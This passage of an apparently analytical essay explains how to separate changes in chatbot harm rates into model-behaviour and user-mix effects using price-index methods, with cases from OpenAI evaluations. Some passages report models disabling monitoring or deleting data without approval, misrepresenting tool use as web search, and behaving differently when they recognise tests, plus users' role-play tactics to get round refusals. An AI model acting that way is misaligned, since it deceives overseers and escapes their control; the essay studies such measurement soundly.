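The forecast for a new model is R(1, 0), its rate on the old prompts. If users then start asking for different things, the forecast fails, but R(1, 0) can still be a good cross rate, and the error helps separate the change in behaviour from the change in mix. This happened with the one large change whose direction the simulation got wrong.

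### Sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2

The rate of disallowed sexual content in production rose from 53.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1 to 88.7 with GPT-5.2, an increase of 67%. The simulation had pointed to a fall. The published rates per 100,000 are:

| | GPT-5.1-era prompts | GPT-5.2-era prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, replayed | 56.2 | not published |
| GPT-5.2, replayed | 37.8 | 100.3 |
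| Production | 53.0 | 88.7 |

Williams and colleagues list the replayed rates in pairs and don't label each run, but the second rate in each GPT-5.4 pair matches a forecast that they identify elsewhere as GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's prompts. The first rate in a pair must then be the older model answering prompts from its own era, which makes 56.2 the rate for GPT-5.1 and 100.3 the rate for GPT-5.2. Both are fairly close to the rates in production.

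The researchers don't split the change into behaviour and mix, but their rates allow half of the calculation:

Laspeyres behaviour index = R(1, 0) / R(0, 0) = 37.8 / 56.2 = 0.67

Paasche mix index = R(1, 1) / R(1, 0) = 100.3 / 37.8 = 2.65

At face value, GPT-5.2 was a third less likely than GPT-5.1 to produce such content in the same situations, but the situations had become far riskier. Someone who saw only the production figures would have concluded that the new model was much worse.

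Fisher's index also requires R(0, 1), the rate for GPT-5.1 on GPT-5.2-era prompts, which the published results don't include. This rate could change the conclusion. If GPT-5.1 had produced 149 per 100,000 on those prompts, the Paasche behaviour index would also be 0.67, and the case for an improvement would be strong. If it had produced only 80, the Paasche index would be 1.25 and Fisher's 0.92, and GPT-5.2 would have been better than GPT-5.1 for the earlier users but worse for the current ones.

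Challenging Prompts also holds the prompts fixed, so it gives some independent evidence of an improvement. GPT-5.1 failed 6.6% of the sexual-content prompts and GPT-5.2 failed 3.9%. But the gap is much smaller in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), where the two models failed 6.7% and 6.0%.

#### Whether the runs are comparable

The same calculation for other types of content gives reason for caution.

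| Type of content | Behaviour index (Laspeyres) | Mix index (Paasche) | Product | Change in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.67 | 2.65 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Hate | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Harassment | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.42 | 4.23 | 1.77 | 1.26 |

On GPT-5.1-era prompts, GPT-5.2 had a lower rate than GPT-5.1 for all nine types of content with published pairs, including the five not shown here. GPT-5.2 may have been a safer model, but the same pattern would appear if its run on the older prompts had used different software that produced fewer harmful replies. Williams and colleagues don't state which version of their software they used for each run.

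The mix index of 4.23 for violent wrongdoing between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is another reason to suspect a mismatch between runs. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the change in prompts altered no category's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. Users could have changed that much more between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but a mismatch is at least as plausible.

Such a mismatch could not be detected from the product of the two indexes, which would stay the same. If the true rate for GPT-5.2 on the older prompts was 50 instead of 37.8, the behaviour index for sexual content would be 0.89 and the mix index 2.01, but their product would still be 1.78. The case therefore shows how to do the calculation, but it is weak evidence about GPT-5.2. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI reran all four combinations with the same software.

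### When the test environment differs from production

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own time in service. The gap between the resulting rate and the production rate measures the mismatch between environments. The gap between GPT-5.4's rates on its own prompts and on GPT-5.2's measures the change in prompts, and is equivalent to the Paasche mix index. For the categories with the largest errors, including calculator hacking, the mismatch between environments contributed more than the change in prompts. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different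 software from that used in production, a problem they have since corrected.

Calculator hacking also shows why replayed and production rates don't belong in the same split. GPT-5.2's production rate was 11.0. Using production figures for R(0, 0) and R(1, 1), but the replayed 1.7 for R(1, 0), would give a behaviour index of 1.7 / 11.0 = 0.15 and a mix index of 35.2 / 1.7 = 20.7. The model would appear to have improved by 85% while its users became 21 times as likely to trigger the behaviour. These results would mainly reflect the test environment's failure to reproduce the behaviour.

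If all four rates come from replay, the change in production splits into three factors:

change in production = behaviour × mix × environment

The environment factor is the new model's ratio of production rate to replayed rate on its own prompts, divided by the same ratio for the old model. For sexual content it is (88.7 / 100.3) / (53.0 / 56.2) = 0.94, so the mismatch between replay and production hardly affects the total. For harassment it is 0.72. The replayed rate was 34.2 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.1, against 70.4 in production, and 37.6 for GPT-5.2, against 56.0. The replayed rate therefore rose by 10% while the production rate fell by 20%. A company shouldn't publish a split for harassment until it understands why the two rates moved in opposite directions.

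An environment factor near 1 is necessary but not sufficient, because the environment could still distort one of the cross rates, which have no production figures to compare against.

Some differences from production are deliberate. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might violate its harassment policy, excluding the effect of the other safety systems around the model. It expected the production rate to be lower, and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. A company has to decide whether "behaviour" means the model alone or the whole product. If it means the product, the replay has to include the filters and system prompt that each version had at the time.

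### Conversations that the earlier model helped to write

A prefix often contains several earlier replies written by the model in service at the time. When GPT-5.2 answers a GPT-5.1-era prefix, it may therefore continue a conversation that it would have steered elsewhere. For example, if GPT-5.1 had already agreed to an erotic role-play, GPT-5.2 would start in the middle of it.

The GPT-5.2-era prefixes also contain GPT-5.2's replies. If GPT-5.2 was more willing to begin such role-plays, its replies would have made the later prefixes riskier, and the calculation would include this effect in the mix index of 2.65. The previous section recommended sorting conversations by what the company knew before the model's first reply for the same reason. A company can check for this problem by repeating the split with only opening messages, which contain no earlier replies but miss anything that goes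 wrong later in a conversation.

The simulation also produces only one reply per prefix. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve results in preliminary experiments. That may hold for single offensive replies, but it is less reassuring for harms that build up gradually, such as the distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations with Claude. If the new model challenges a false belief in its first reply, the user may never send the messages that follow in the log.

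OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Agents and their tools

Coding agents are harder to replay because a single task may involve hundreds of actions, such as editing files or querying a database. The files and databases will have changed since the original task, and an untested model with access to the live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

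OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the imitating model the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They then had a separate model pick the real continuation from pairs containing one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. When the imitating model did not have the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

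The record of the original task helps most when the new model takes the same steps, because the simulator can then return the original results. If the new model takes different steps, the simulator has to generate more of the results itself. The environment may therefore be less realistic for the new model than for the old one, which could bias the behaviour index.

OpenAI has since used this method to compare successive models. For GPT-5.5, it took prefixes from the internal use of both GPT-5.4 and a near-final GPT-5.5, and had both models continue each one. Pooling prompts from the two periods gives a single behaviour index on an intermediate mix, much like the shared mix in the reweighting method. Pooling can't give a mix index, because the prompts are no longer separated by period. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all the cases were low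 severity.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's continuations and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's as seriously misaligned, for actions such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without approval. The behaviour index on this mix of tasks is 34 / 73 = 0.47. The comparison doesn't cover ChatGPT users, and OpenAI warns against treating it as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

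The comparison would also mislead if one model behaved better because it recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model did so, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but the exclusion catches only awareness that appears in the written reasoning, and the same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's.

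Models recognising that they are being tested seems to be a smaller problem in ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish real conversations from tests, it classed 5.12% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of traditional safety and capability tests.

### Which prompts and models to keep

Harm rates can vary widely while a single model version is in use, so the result depends on which weeks the prompts come from. Williams and colleagues drew their prompts from a long period of past traffic, but later concluded that the most recent prompts might have given better forecasts. That conclusion is tentative because OpenAI's changes to system prompts may explain some of the weekly variation. The weekly comparison also excludes GPT-5.4, because its data covered too little of its time in service.

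Replaying prompts could resolve part of this uncertainty. If a company ran the same model with the same system prompt on every week's prompts, any differences between weeks beyond chance would have to come from the prompts.

Splitting the change between two published harm rates into user and model effects requires prompts that represent the whole of both periods, although the most recent prompts may be best for a forecast. A company that reports quarterly should therefore sample throughout the quarter and keep its inclusion rules constant. OpenAI's sample covers only people who allow the company to use their data for model improvement, so a change in who opts out would alter the sample even if overall use stayed the same.

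The old model's rate on the new prompts, R(0, 1), is probably the easiest of the four to lose. Nobody can measure it until the new model has been in service for a while, and by then the company may have retired the old one. The company would also need to keep the old model's system prompt, tools and filters, because they affect its replies. An old model's results can also change, as when GPT-5.2's reported failure rate on sexual-content prompts rose from 3.9% to 6.0% between two system cards. OpenAI explains that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models and that the tests themselves vary somewhat.

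If the company has deleted its old prompts but kept the old model, it can run both models on current prompts. This gives the Paasche behaviour index, which is the relevant one for today's users. If the company has kept the old prompts but lost the old model, it can measure only how the new model's harm rate differs between the two sets of prompts. It would have to estimate the old model's harm rate on current prompts from categories, which has the problems described in the previous section.

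### Public prompts as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot see a company's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this approach in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 between earlier ChatGPT models and people who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. They had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the results with OpenAI's production rates.

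Public prompts from WildChat gave a rough guide to production rates. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. In a direct comparison on three models, Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private prompts. Estimates from WildChat were right about which of two models had the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

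Running every model on the same WildChat prompts is like pricing a very old shopping basket. The ratio of two models' harm rates on those prompts is a behaviour index, but for the users of 2023 and 2024. WildChat has no data on how current users differ from them, so it can't produce a mix index. If an outsider divided the change in a company's published harm rate by a WildChat behaviour index, the result would combine the change in mix with every error caused by using WildChat prompts in place of the company's own.

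The basket also contains few modern uses. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for the others. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 for all misalignment categories, but larger errors in the agent-related categories are unsurprising because ordinary chats from 2023 contain few agent tasks.

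Public prompts allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their private logs. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and their ranking was almost identical in both tests, with a correlation of 0.973. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order when they repeated the test with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

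## Linking many periods and model versions

WildChat's prompts from 2023 and 2024 resemble current traffic a little less every month. The same happens to any series that compares each new period with one early period, which statisticians call a fixed base. The alternative is chain-linking, which compares each period only with the one before and multiplies the results. With R(a, b) still meaning the harm rate of period a's model on period b's mix, one link of the behaviour index is

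F(t−1 → t) = √[R(t, t−1) / R(t−1, t−1) × R(t, t) / R(t−1, t)]

and the chain from period 0 to period T is

F(0 → 1) × F(1 → 2) × … × F(T−1 → T)

The mix index has its own chain. The two indexes multiply to the total change in every link, so the two chains multiply to the total change over the whole series.

### Why a fixed base ages

Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US economic growth in 1998 at the prices of different years. Growth was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Products whose relative prices fall, especially computers, tend to sell in fast-growing quantities, and an old base year values that growth at the old high prices.

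The mix index for harm rates can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an early model gave harmful replies in 2,000 of every 100,000 medical conversations and in 50 of every 100,000 others. Medical conversations were 1% of the traffic, so the overall rate was 69.5 per 100,000. The company then reduced the medical rate to 50 before medical conversations grew to 30% of the traffic. A chained index follows these changes in order. Its behaviour index falls to 50 / 69.5 = 0.719, and its mix index stays at 1.000 because medical conversations were no riskier than the rest when their share grew. A fixed-base Fisher index compares only the first and last periods. It gives 0.238 for behaviour and 3.02 for the mix, as if users had become three times as risky. These figures depend partly on how the early model would have treated today's users, which is a legitimate but increasingly remote comparison.

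A base month several years old also shares far fewer products with the current month than the previous month does. Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, reports that in many economies 2% or 3% of price quotes disappear every month as products come and go. If prices and quantities also follow fairly smooth trends, chaining narrows the gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, so the choice between them matters less.

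Chained figures for the parts don't sum to the chained total, and Whelan shows how easily this misleads people. US output grew by 3.8% a year from 1996 to 1998. Subtracting the computer industry's inflation-adjusted output from the total seems to show that the rest of the economy grew by only 2.1%, which is much too low. Likewise, a company that wants its behaviour series without coding has to leave coding out and recalculate every link, rather than subtract coding from the published series.

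### Chain drift in the running example

If all harm rates and shares return to their starting values, a chained index should return to 1. Any deviation from 1 is called chain drift. In 1901, Correa Walsh proposed testing for it by adding an artificial last period identical to the first and checking whether the links multiply to 1.

Take the invented chatbot from period 0 to period 1 and straight back. The chained Laspeyres index is

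48.3 / 61 × 100 / 77.5 = 0.792 × 1.290 = 1.022

which implies that the model has become 2.2% worse, although it is the same model with the same users. The chained Fisher index ends at exactly 1, because Fisher's formula passes the time reversal test.

That test covers only two periods. We can add a third, period 2, in which the mix is 70% coding, 25% general writing and 5% personal conversations, with harm rates of 12, 40 and 500 per 100,000. Pairing each of the three models with each of the three mixes gives nine overall rates.

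| | Mix of period 0 | Mix of period 1 | Mix of period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of period 0 | 61 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Model of period 1 | 48.3 | 77.5 | 31.85 |
| Model of period 2 | 69.2 | 118 | 43.4 |

After period 2 the company brings back its original model, and the original mix returns too.

| Link | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 48.3 / 61 = 0.792 | 77.5 / 100 = 0.775 | 0.783 |
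| 1 → 2 | 118 / 77.5 = 1.523 | 43.4 / 31.85 = 1.363 | 1.440 |
| 2 → 0 | 39.5 / 43.4 = 0.910 | 61 / 69.2 = 0.881 | 0.896 |
| Product of the links | **1.097** | **0.931** | **1.011** |

Fisher's index drifts much less than the other two, but it still shows a deterioration of 1.1% that never happened. The chained mix index ends at 0.989, and the two chains multiply to exactly 1, so their product does not reveal the drift. Bennet's differences also drift. They are −17.6, +26.0 and −6.05 per 100,000, which add up to about +2.4 instead of zero.

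Drift arises because a category's weight changes from link to link. For example, the harm rate for general writing falls from 50 to 45 to 40 and then jumps back to 50. Both falls involve period 1, when writing accounted for only 17% of all harm. The jump back involves periods 2 and 0, when writing accounted for 23% and 25%, so the jump counts for more than the falls it reverses.

### Frequent links and swinging traffic

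In 1983 Szulc used the word "bouncing" for prices that go up and down without a trend, and Diewert credits him with showing how badly a chained Laspeyres index performs on such prices. The international manual on consumer prices nevertheless recommended chained Fisher and similar indexes in 2004, because its authors had not realised that these could drift too.

In Diewert's example, two products normally cost $1 each, and only one of them changes in price or quantity. It goes on sale at half price, and purchases jump from 10 units to 5,000. When the price returns to normal, shoppers have stocked up and buy only one unit. In the fourth period they buy 10 again. Prices and quantities are now back where they started, but the chained Fisher index is 0.979 and the chained Laspeyres index is 1.872. Prices don't change when purchases recover from one unit to 10, so the final link is 1 and doesn't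 offset the earlier ones. Diewert modelled the jump to 5,000 units on Dutch sales of a detergent, which rose about a thousandfold during a half-price offer.

In *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2009) used 15 months of checkout records from over 100 Australian supermarkets to measure how the frequency of linking affects a chained index. For toilet paper, a chained Fisher index showed a price rise of 0.4% with quarterly links, a fall of 1.4% with monthly links and a fall of 20% with weekly links. In the final version (2011), the choice of time unit changed the chained Fisher result by between 0.28% and 29.73%, depending on the product. With a non-superlative formula, the largest difference exceeded 46,000%.

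Chatbot users can't stockpile conversations, so a harm series should avoid the worst of this drift. The behaviour index also drifts only if both harm rates and shares change. If the rates within categories stay constant, every link is exactly 1, however much the mix changes. But the share of schoolwork rises and falls with school terms, and measured rates change from week to week because of system-prompt edits and chance. Weekly links would multiply many of these changes together. If the loop in the example repeated every three weeks, the chained Fisher index would reach 1.20 within a year.

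Quarterly or annual links are therefore safer than weekly ones. For strongly seasonal traffic, a company can also compare each month directly with the same month a year earlier, a method that Diewert describes for Japanese retail prices. This gives no month-to-month series, but school holidays then affect both months being compared. Comparing distant periods directly is also a useful check on any chain. In the running example, the chain from period 0 to period 2 gives 0.783 × 1.440 = 1.128, while the direct Fisher index is 1.116. If the gap between the chained and direct indexes grows every year, the company is probably linking too often.

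### Averaging over every route

A more thorough remedy comes from comparisons of price levels between countries, which have no natural order. It is called GEKS, after Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc. Ivancic and colleagues adapted it to time series by treating each month as if it were a country. For the chatbot it works as follows:

1. Calculate the direct Fisher index for every pair of periods: 0.783 from 0 to 1, 1.440 from 1 to 2, and 1.116 from 0 to 2.
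2. To compare periods 0 and 2, go through each period in turn. The route through period 1 gives 1.128. The routes "through" periods 0 and 2 are just the direct comparison, so both give 1.116.
3. Take the geometric mean of the three results, which is 1.120.
4. Do the same for the other pairs, which gives 0.781 from 0 to 1 and 1.435 from 1 to 2.

Now 0.781 × 1.435 = 1.120 (from unrounded figures), so the chained and direct results agree. Returning to period 0 also brings the index back to exactly 1. Both always hold because the averaging in effect gives each period a single level, and every index is the ratio of two levels. Statisticians call such methods multilateral because every comparison uses all the periods.

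In the Australian data, monthly chained Fisher indexes were lower than GEKS for at least 15 of the 19 product groups, by as much as 5.1% over the 15 months. The UK's Office for National Statistics has used a version of GEKS with Törnqvist indexes instead of Fisher indexes for supermarket checkout data since March 2026. A harm series should keep Fisher's formula here too, because some categories have no harmful conversations.

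#### Revised history or a splice

The drawback of GEKS is that new data change old results. Before period 2, the company would have published 0.783 for the change from period 0 to period 1. Adding the period 2 data changes that figure to 0.781. A larger revision could look like an attempt to rewrite an inconvenient report.

Ivancic and colleagues leave published figures unrevised. They calculate GEKS over a moving window of 13 months and use only the latest monthly change to extend the series. For the chatbot, this would give 0.783 × 1.435 = 1.124, between 1.128 from chaining and 1.120 from full GEKS. Splicing brings back some of the drift, as ONS acknowledges. In the Australian data, the spliced series differed from full GEKS by no more than 0.16%, though it had only two months to diverge.

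*Scanner data in inflation measurement* (Białek and Beręsewicz, 2020) gives formulas for splicing the new window onto the old one at the latest month they share, the earliest, the middle one, or every shared month with the results averaged. Diewert considers the average the safest, and ONS uses it with a 25-month window. A company that reports harm rates should choose its rule before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick the rule that gives the more attractive figure.

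Nava and Zoia (2021), in *A Novel Multi-Period and Multilateral Price Index*, propose an index whose earlier values don't need revising when a new period is added. It uses any product present in at least two periods. But it assumes that all prices move roughly in proportion to a common set of reference prices. Harm rates often won't move together like this, since a new model may improve at coding while it gets worse at emotional support.

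GEKS is easy to compute if a company works from categories, because it can calculate all the cross rates from each period's shares and rates. Measuring cross rates by re-running prompts takes a lot of work. Thirteen periods with 13 different models would need 156 cross rates, compared with 24 for a simple chain, and the oldest model would still have to run on the newest prompts. For most companies, quarterly chain-linking with an annual direct check seems a reasonable compromise.

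### Products that appear or vanish

If a category exists in only one of two periods, the simplest response is to calculate the link from the categories present in both. Suppose a chatbot's maker adds an agent, a product that carries out tasks with software tools, in the second quarter. Harm rates for both products are per 100,000 responses.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
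| Chat: share of responses | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Chat: harm rate | 77.5 | 69.75 | 69.75 |
| Agent: share of responses | none | 20% | 20% |
| Agent: harm rate | none | 500 | 250 |
| Overall harm rate | **77.5** | **155.8** | **105.8** |
| Behaviour index, matched categories only | **1.000** | **0.900** | **0.611** |

In quarter 2 the overall harm rate doubles, but the matched index falls by 10% because it covers only chat. The agent enters the index in quarter 3, when it first has an earlier rate for comparison, and its harm rate halves that quarter. The index therefore includes the fall in the agent's harm rate but not the rise in the overall rate when the agent was introduced, so the company can report that behaviour has improved by 39% since quarter 1 even though the overall rate is 37% higher.

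Suppose the company withdraws the agent in quarter 4. The service is back to chat alone, with a harm rate 10% below where it started, but the chained index remains at 0.611. A direct comparison between quarters 1 and 4 would give the correct 0.900. GEKS would reduce the chained index's error by including the direct comparison in its average. But it can't fix the omission in quarter 2, because a new category affects GEKS only through pairs of periods that both include it.

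The market for AI models shows how much a matched index can miss. *The Price of Intelligence* reports that a matched index, which followed the posted price of each existing model, fell by about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. A hedonic index, which also accounted for capability, fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Half of the hedonic index's total fall came in two months, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini appeared, while the prices of existing models hardly moved. The matched index missed the improvements that new products brought to that market, whereas the new product in the chatbot example brought harm.

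#### Entry and exit as separate terms

Wang compares credit scores using only the products present in both periods, and reports the effects of arriving and departing products as two separate terms. In one simulation, a product that made up 40% of the old portfolio disappeared, and a new product made up 30% of the new portfolio. The measure of how well the scores separated good borrowers from bad fell from 68.9% to 55.0%. After Wang removed the two products and adjusted for changes in the mix of the rest, the remaining change was −1.4%, so the bank had no reason to rebuild its model.

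Wang subtracts, but ratios are easier to chain:

total change = entry × behaviour × mix × exit

Entry is the new overall rate divided by the new rate for shared categories alone. Exit is the old rate for shared categories divided by the old overall rate. In quarter 2, entry is 155.8 / 69.75 = 2.234, behaviour is 0.900, and the other two factors are 1, so the product is the observed 2.010. By quarter 3, the chained values are 2.234 for entry and 0.611 for behaviour. Their product is 1.365, the actual ratio of the quarter 3 rate to the quarter 1 rate. Reporting both values lets readers see that much of the improvement in behaviour came from repairing a product that had raised the harm rate when it was introduced.

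#### Estimating the missing rate

The company could instead run its quarter 1 model on the agent's prompts to obtain the missing harm rate. If the old model's rate on those tasks were 800, the Paasche behaviour index for quarter 2 would be

155.8 / (0.8 × 77.5 + 0.2 × 800) = 0.702

The Laspeyres index would stay at 0.900 because the old mix contains no agent tasks, so Fisher's index would be 0.795. The launch would appear in the mix index, at 2.53.

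That is a fair account if the old model could have done the work, but a model that can't use the tools may fail at most tasks without harming anyone. If its rate were only 50, Fisher's behaviour index would be 1.396, and the new model would seem 40% worse largely because it can do the tasks well enough to cause harm. Williams and colleagues warn that their successful forecasts with old prompts are not evidence that the method works when a model's capabilities suddenly expand. Re-running prompts therefore suits a new product that relies mainly on existing capabilities, such as an existing coding model in a new app, but a separate entry term is less misleading for a new capability.

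### Calendar links and release links

A company can link its series every quarter or at every model release. Calendar links suit public reports because everyone knows the dates in advance and the company can't move them to avoid a bad month. But suppose the mix stays as it was in period 0 and the new model replaces the old one halfway through a quarter. The overall rate falls from 61 to 54.65 in that quarter and to 48.3 in the next. The two links are 0.896 and 0.884, so a single improvement looks like two smaller ones. A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. If a faulty version doubles the harm rate for one week out of 13, the quarterly rate rises by only about 8%.

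Release links compare each version with its predecessor, which is usually the comparison a safety team wants. But they miss changes made to a version after its release. Suppose a release lowers harm rates by 10%, later edits to the system prompt raise them by 15%, and the next release lowers them by 10% again. A chain of releases alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The full chain is 0.9 × 1.15 × 0.9 = 0.93, so almost two-thirds of the apparent improvement is false. A release series therefore needs a second link for each version, comparing its first weeks in service with its last. Those weeks may contain few conversations if the company introduces and retires models gradually. In their weekly analysis, Williams and colleagues excluded weeks with less than half the usual sample.

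Several models often serve traffic at once, and comparing their overall harm rates directly can be badly misleading. Suppose paying customers get the invented chatbot's new model first, and their mix is 80% coding, 15% general writing and 5% personal conversations. Everyone else stays with the old model, and their mix is 40%, 35% and 25%. The new model's harm rate is 28.15 per 100,000 and the old model's is 121.5. The new model appears 77% safer, although its harm rates within each category are only 10% to 25% lower.

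The overlap helps if the company assigns users to the two models at random. Both models then receive the same mix in the same weeks, and dividing one model's harm rate by the other's gives a behaviour index for that mix without estimating a cross rate. The company could use these results for its release links and publish them beside a quarterly series for the whole service. In that series, each category's harm rate would be an average over all the models in use, weighted by how many of the category's conversations each model handled. A shift of users from the old model to the new one would then count as a change in behaviour rather than mix.

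## When the model changes who uses it and how

Fisher's formula treats the model and its users as separate causes, but users respond to the model. A new version that refuses more requests may lose some of the people who made them, and one with a warmer manner may attract people in distress. The formula attributes the effect of both changes to the user mix, even though the model caused them.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of feedback performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which change the traffic because drivers act on them. To anyone who ignores the feedback, its effect looks like an independent change in the population. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) describes a case closer to the chatbot's, in which a recommendation system retains more of the users whose interests it captures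 well, so their share of the population grows.

Users care about a model's manner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users objected. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of them preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that people often valued the relationship they had built with it over months of use. Posts under a protest hashtag can't show how many people left, or whether those who left had riskier conversations than average.

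During the same dispute, in September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Switching changes GPT-4o's mix more directly, by moving risky messages out of its traffic. That could lower GPT-4o's harm rate even if its reply to any given message stayed the same.

### What users do after a refusal

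Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how users react to refusals in the logs of 15 deployed models, taken from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar public collection. The method relies on the randomness in how a language model chooses its words, which means the same prompt may get an answer one day and a refusal the next. In the logs of one version of GPT-4 Turbo, ten conversations opened with the same request for a cartoon episode about hypnosis. The model refused nine times and complied once. If chance alone decided which users got an answer, any systematic difference between what they did next and what the refused users did next is an effect of the refusal.

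Few prompts repeat word for word, so Kireyev also used a statistical model to compare refused and answered prompts with similar content and similar scores from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which rates text for signs of harm. The outcome was whether the user wrote again after the first reply. The adjustment makes a large difference for some models. Koala-13b users wrote again 21 percentage points less often after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted gap was only 3 points, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue anyway.

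Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and traffic sample. Seven showed a clear fall of 2.9 to 17.4 points, and the other six showed no distinguishable effect. GPT-4o appears twice, once with general traffic and once with a sample that Kireyev enriched with risky prompts. The last two rows follow from Kireyev's analysis of labelling errors.

| GPT-4o | General traffic | Risk-enriched sample |
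|---|---|---|
| Effect of a refusal on writing again | −7.6 points | −2.9 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −12.6 to −2.7 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| Users who would write again after an answer | about 18% | about 10% |
| Users who wrote again after a refusal | about 10% | about 7% |

The smaller figure for the enriched sample doesn't show that risky users mind refusals less. Both estimates use only prompts with a moderation score above 0.01, and among these the general-traffic prompts were, if anything, riskier, with a median score of 0.18 against 0.14 for the enriched sample. The confidence intervals also overlap, and if the samples are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

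Both results suggest that stricter refusals would shrink the risky part of traffic for a company that counts harm per reply. At the rate for general traffic, 1,000 extra refusals would mean about 76 fewer users writing again, and Fisher's formula would count the missing exchanges as a change in mix. A company that counts harm per conversation wouldn't see this effect, because those conversations had already begun. The figure of 76 is rough because Kireyev's estimate is based on requests that GPT-4o refused, and a stricter policy would also cover milder ones.

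Most of the users who write again persist with the refused request. Across the 13 combinations, 58% of their messages repeated or rephrased it, and another 20% tried to get round the refusal with tactics such as role play or threats. After an answer, only 6.5% of messages used such tactics, though some of this gap probably existed before the refusal, because the refused users had asked for riskier things. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo logs, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message prompts the model to try again, and the model often then produced what it had refused. A stricter model might therefore receive fewer risky messages, but from more determined users. If messages from more and less determined users fall in the same category, the behaviour index would count the added determination as worse behaviour by the model.

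Kireyev did not measure whether users left the service. A policy change would also expose the same person to many refusals instead of one. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that people may take an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence, so a new policy could have a larger effect than the effect of a single refusal implies.

### A stricter model that loses half its risky users

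Suppose the invented chatbot starts with its original mix and an overall harm rate of 61 per 100,000. A stricter version then halves the harm rate in personal conversations, from 400 to 200. Its refusals also annoy users, so half of the personal conversations disappear. Nothing else changes.

| Category | Conversations, old model | Harmful, old model | Conversations, new model | Harmful, new model |
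|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.0 million | 600 | 6.0 million | 600 |
| General writing and advice | 3.0 million | 1,500 | 3.0 million | 1,500 |
| Personal and emotional | 1.0 million | 4,000 | 0.5 million | 1,000 |
| All traffic | **10.0 million** | **6,100** | **9.5 million** | **3,100** |

The overall harm rate falls by 47%, to 32.6 per 100,000. The cross rates are 41 for the new model on the old mix and 43.2 for the old model on the new mix, so

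behaviour index = √(0.672 × 0.756) = 0.713

mix index = √(0.708 × 0.796) = 0.750

In Bennet's differences, behaviour accounts for 15.3 points of the 28.4-point fall in the rate, and the mix accounts for the other 13.1. Almost half of the fall therefore counts as a change in users, although only the model changed independently.

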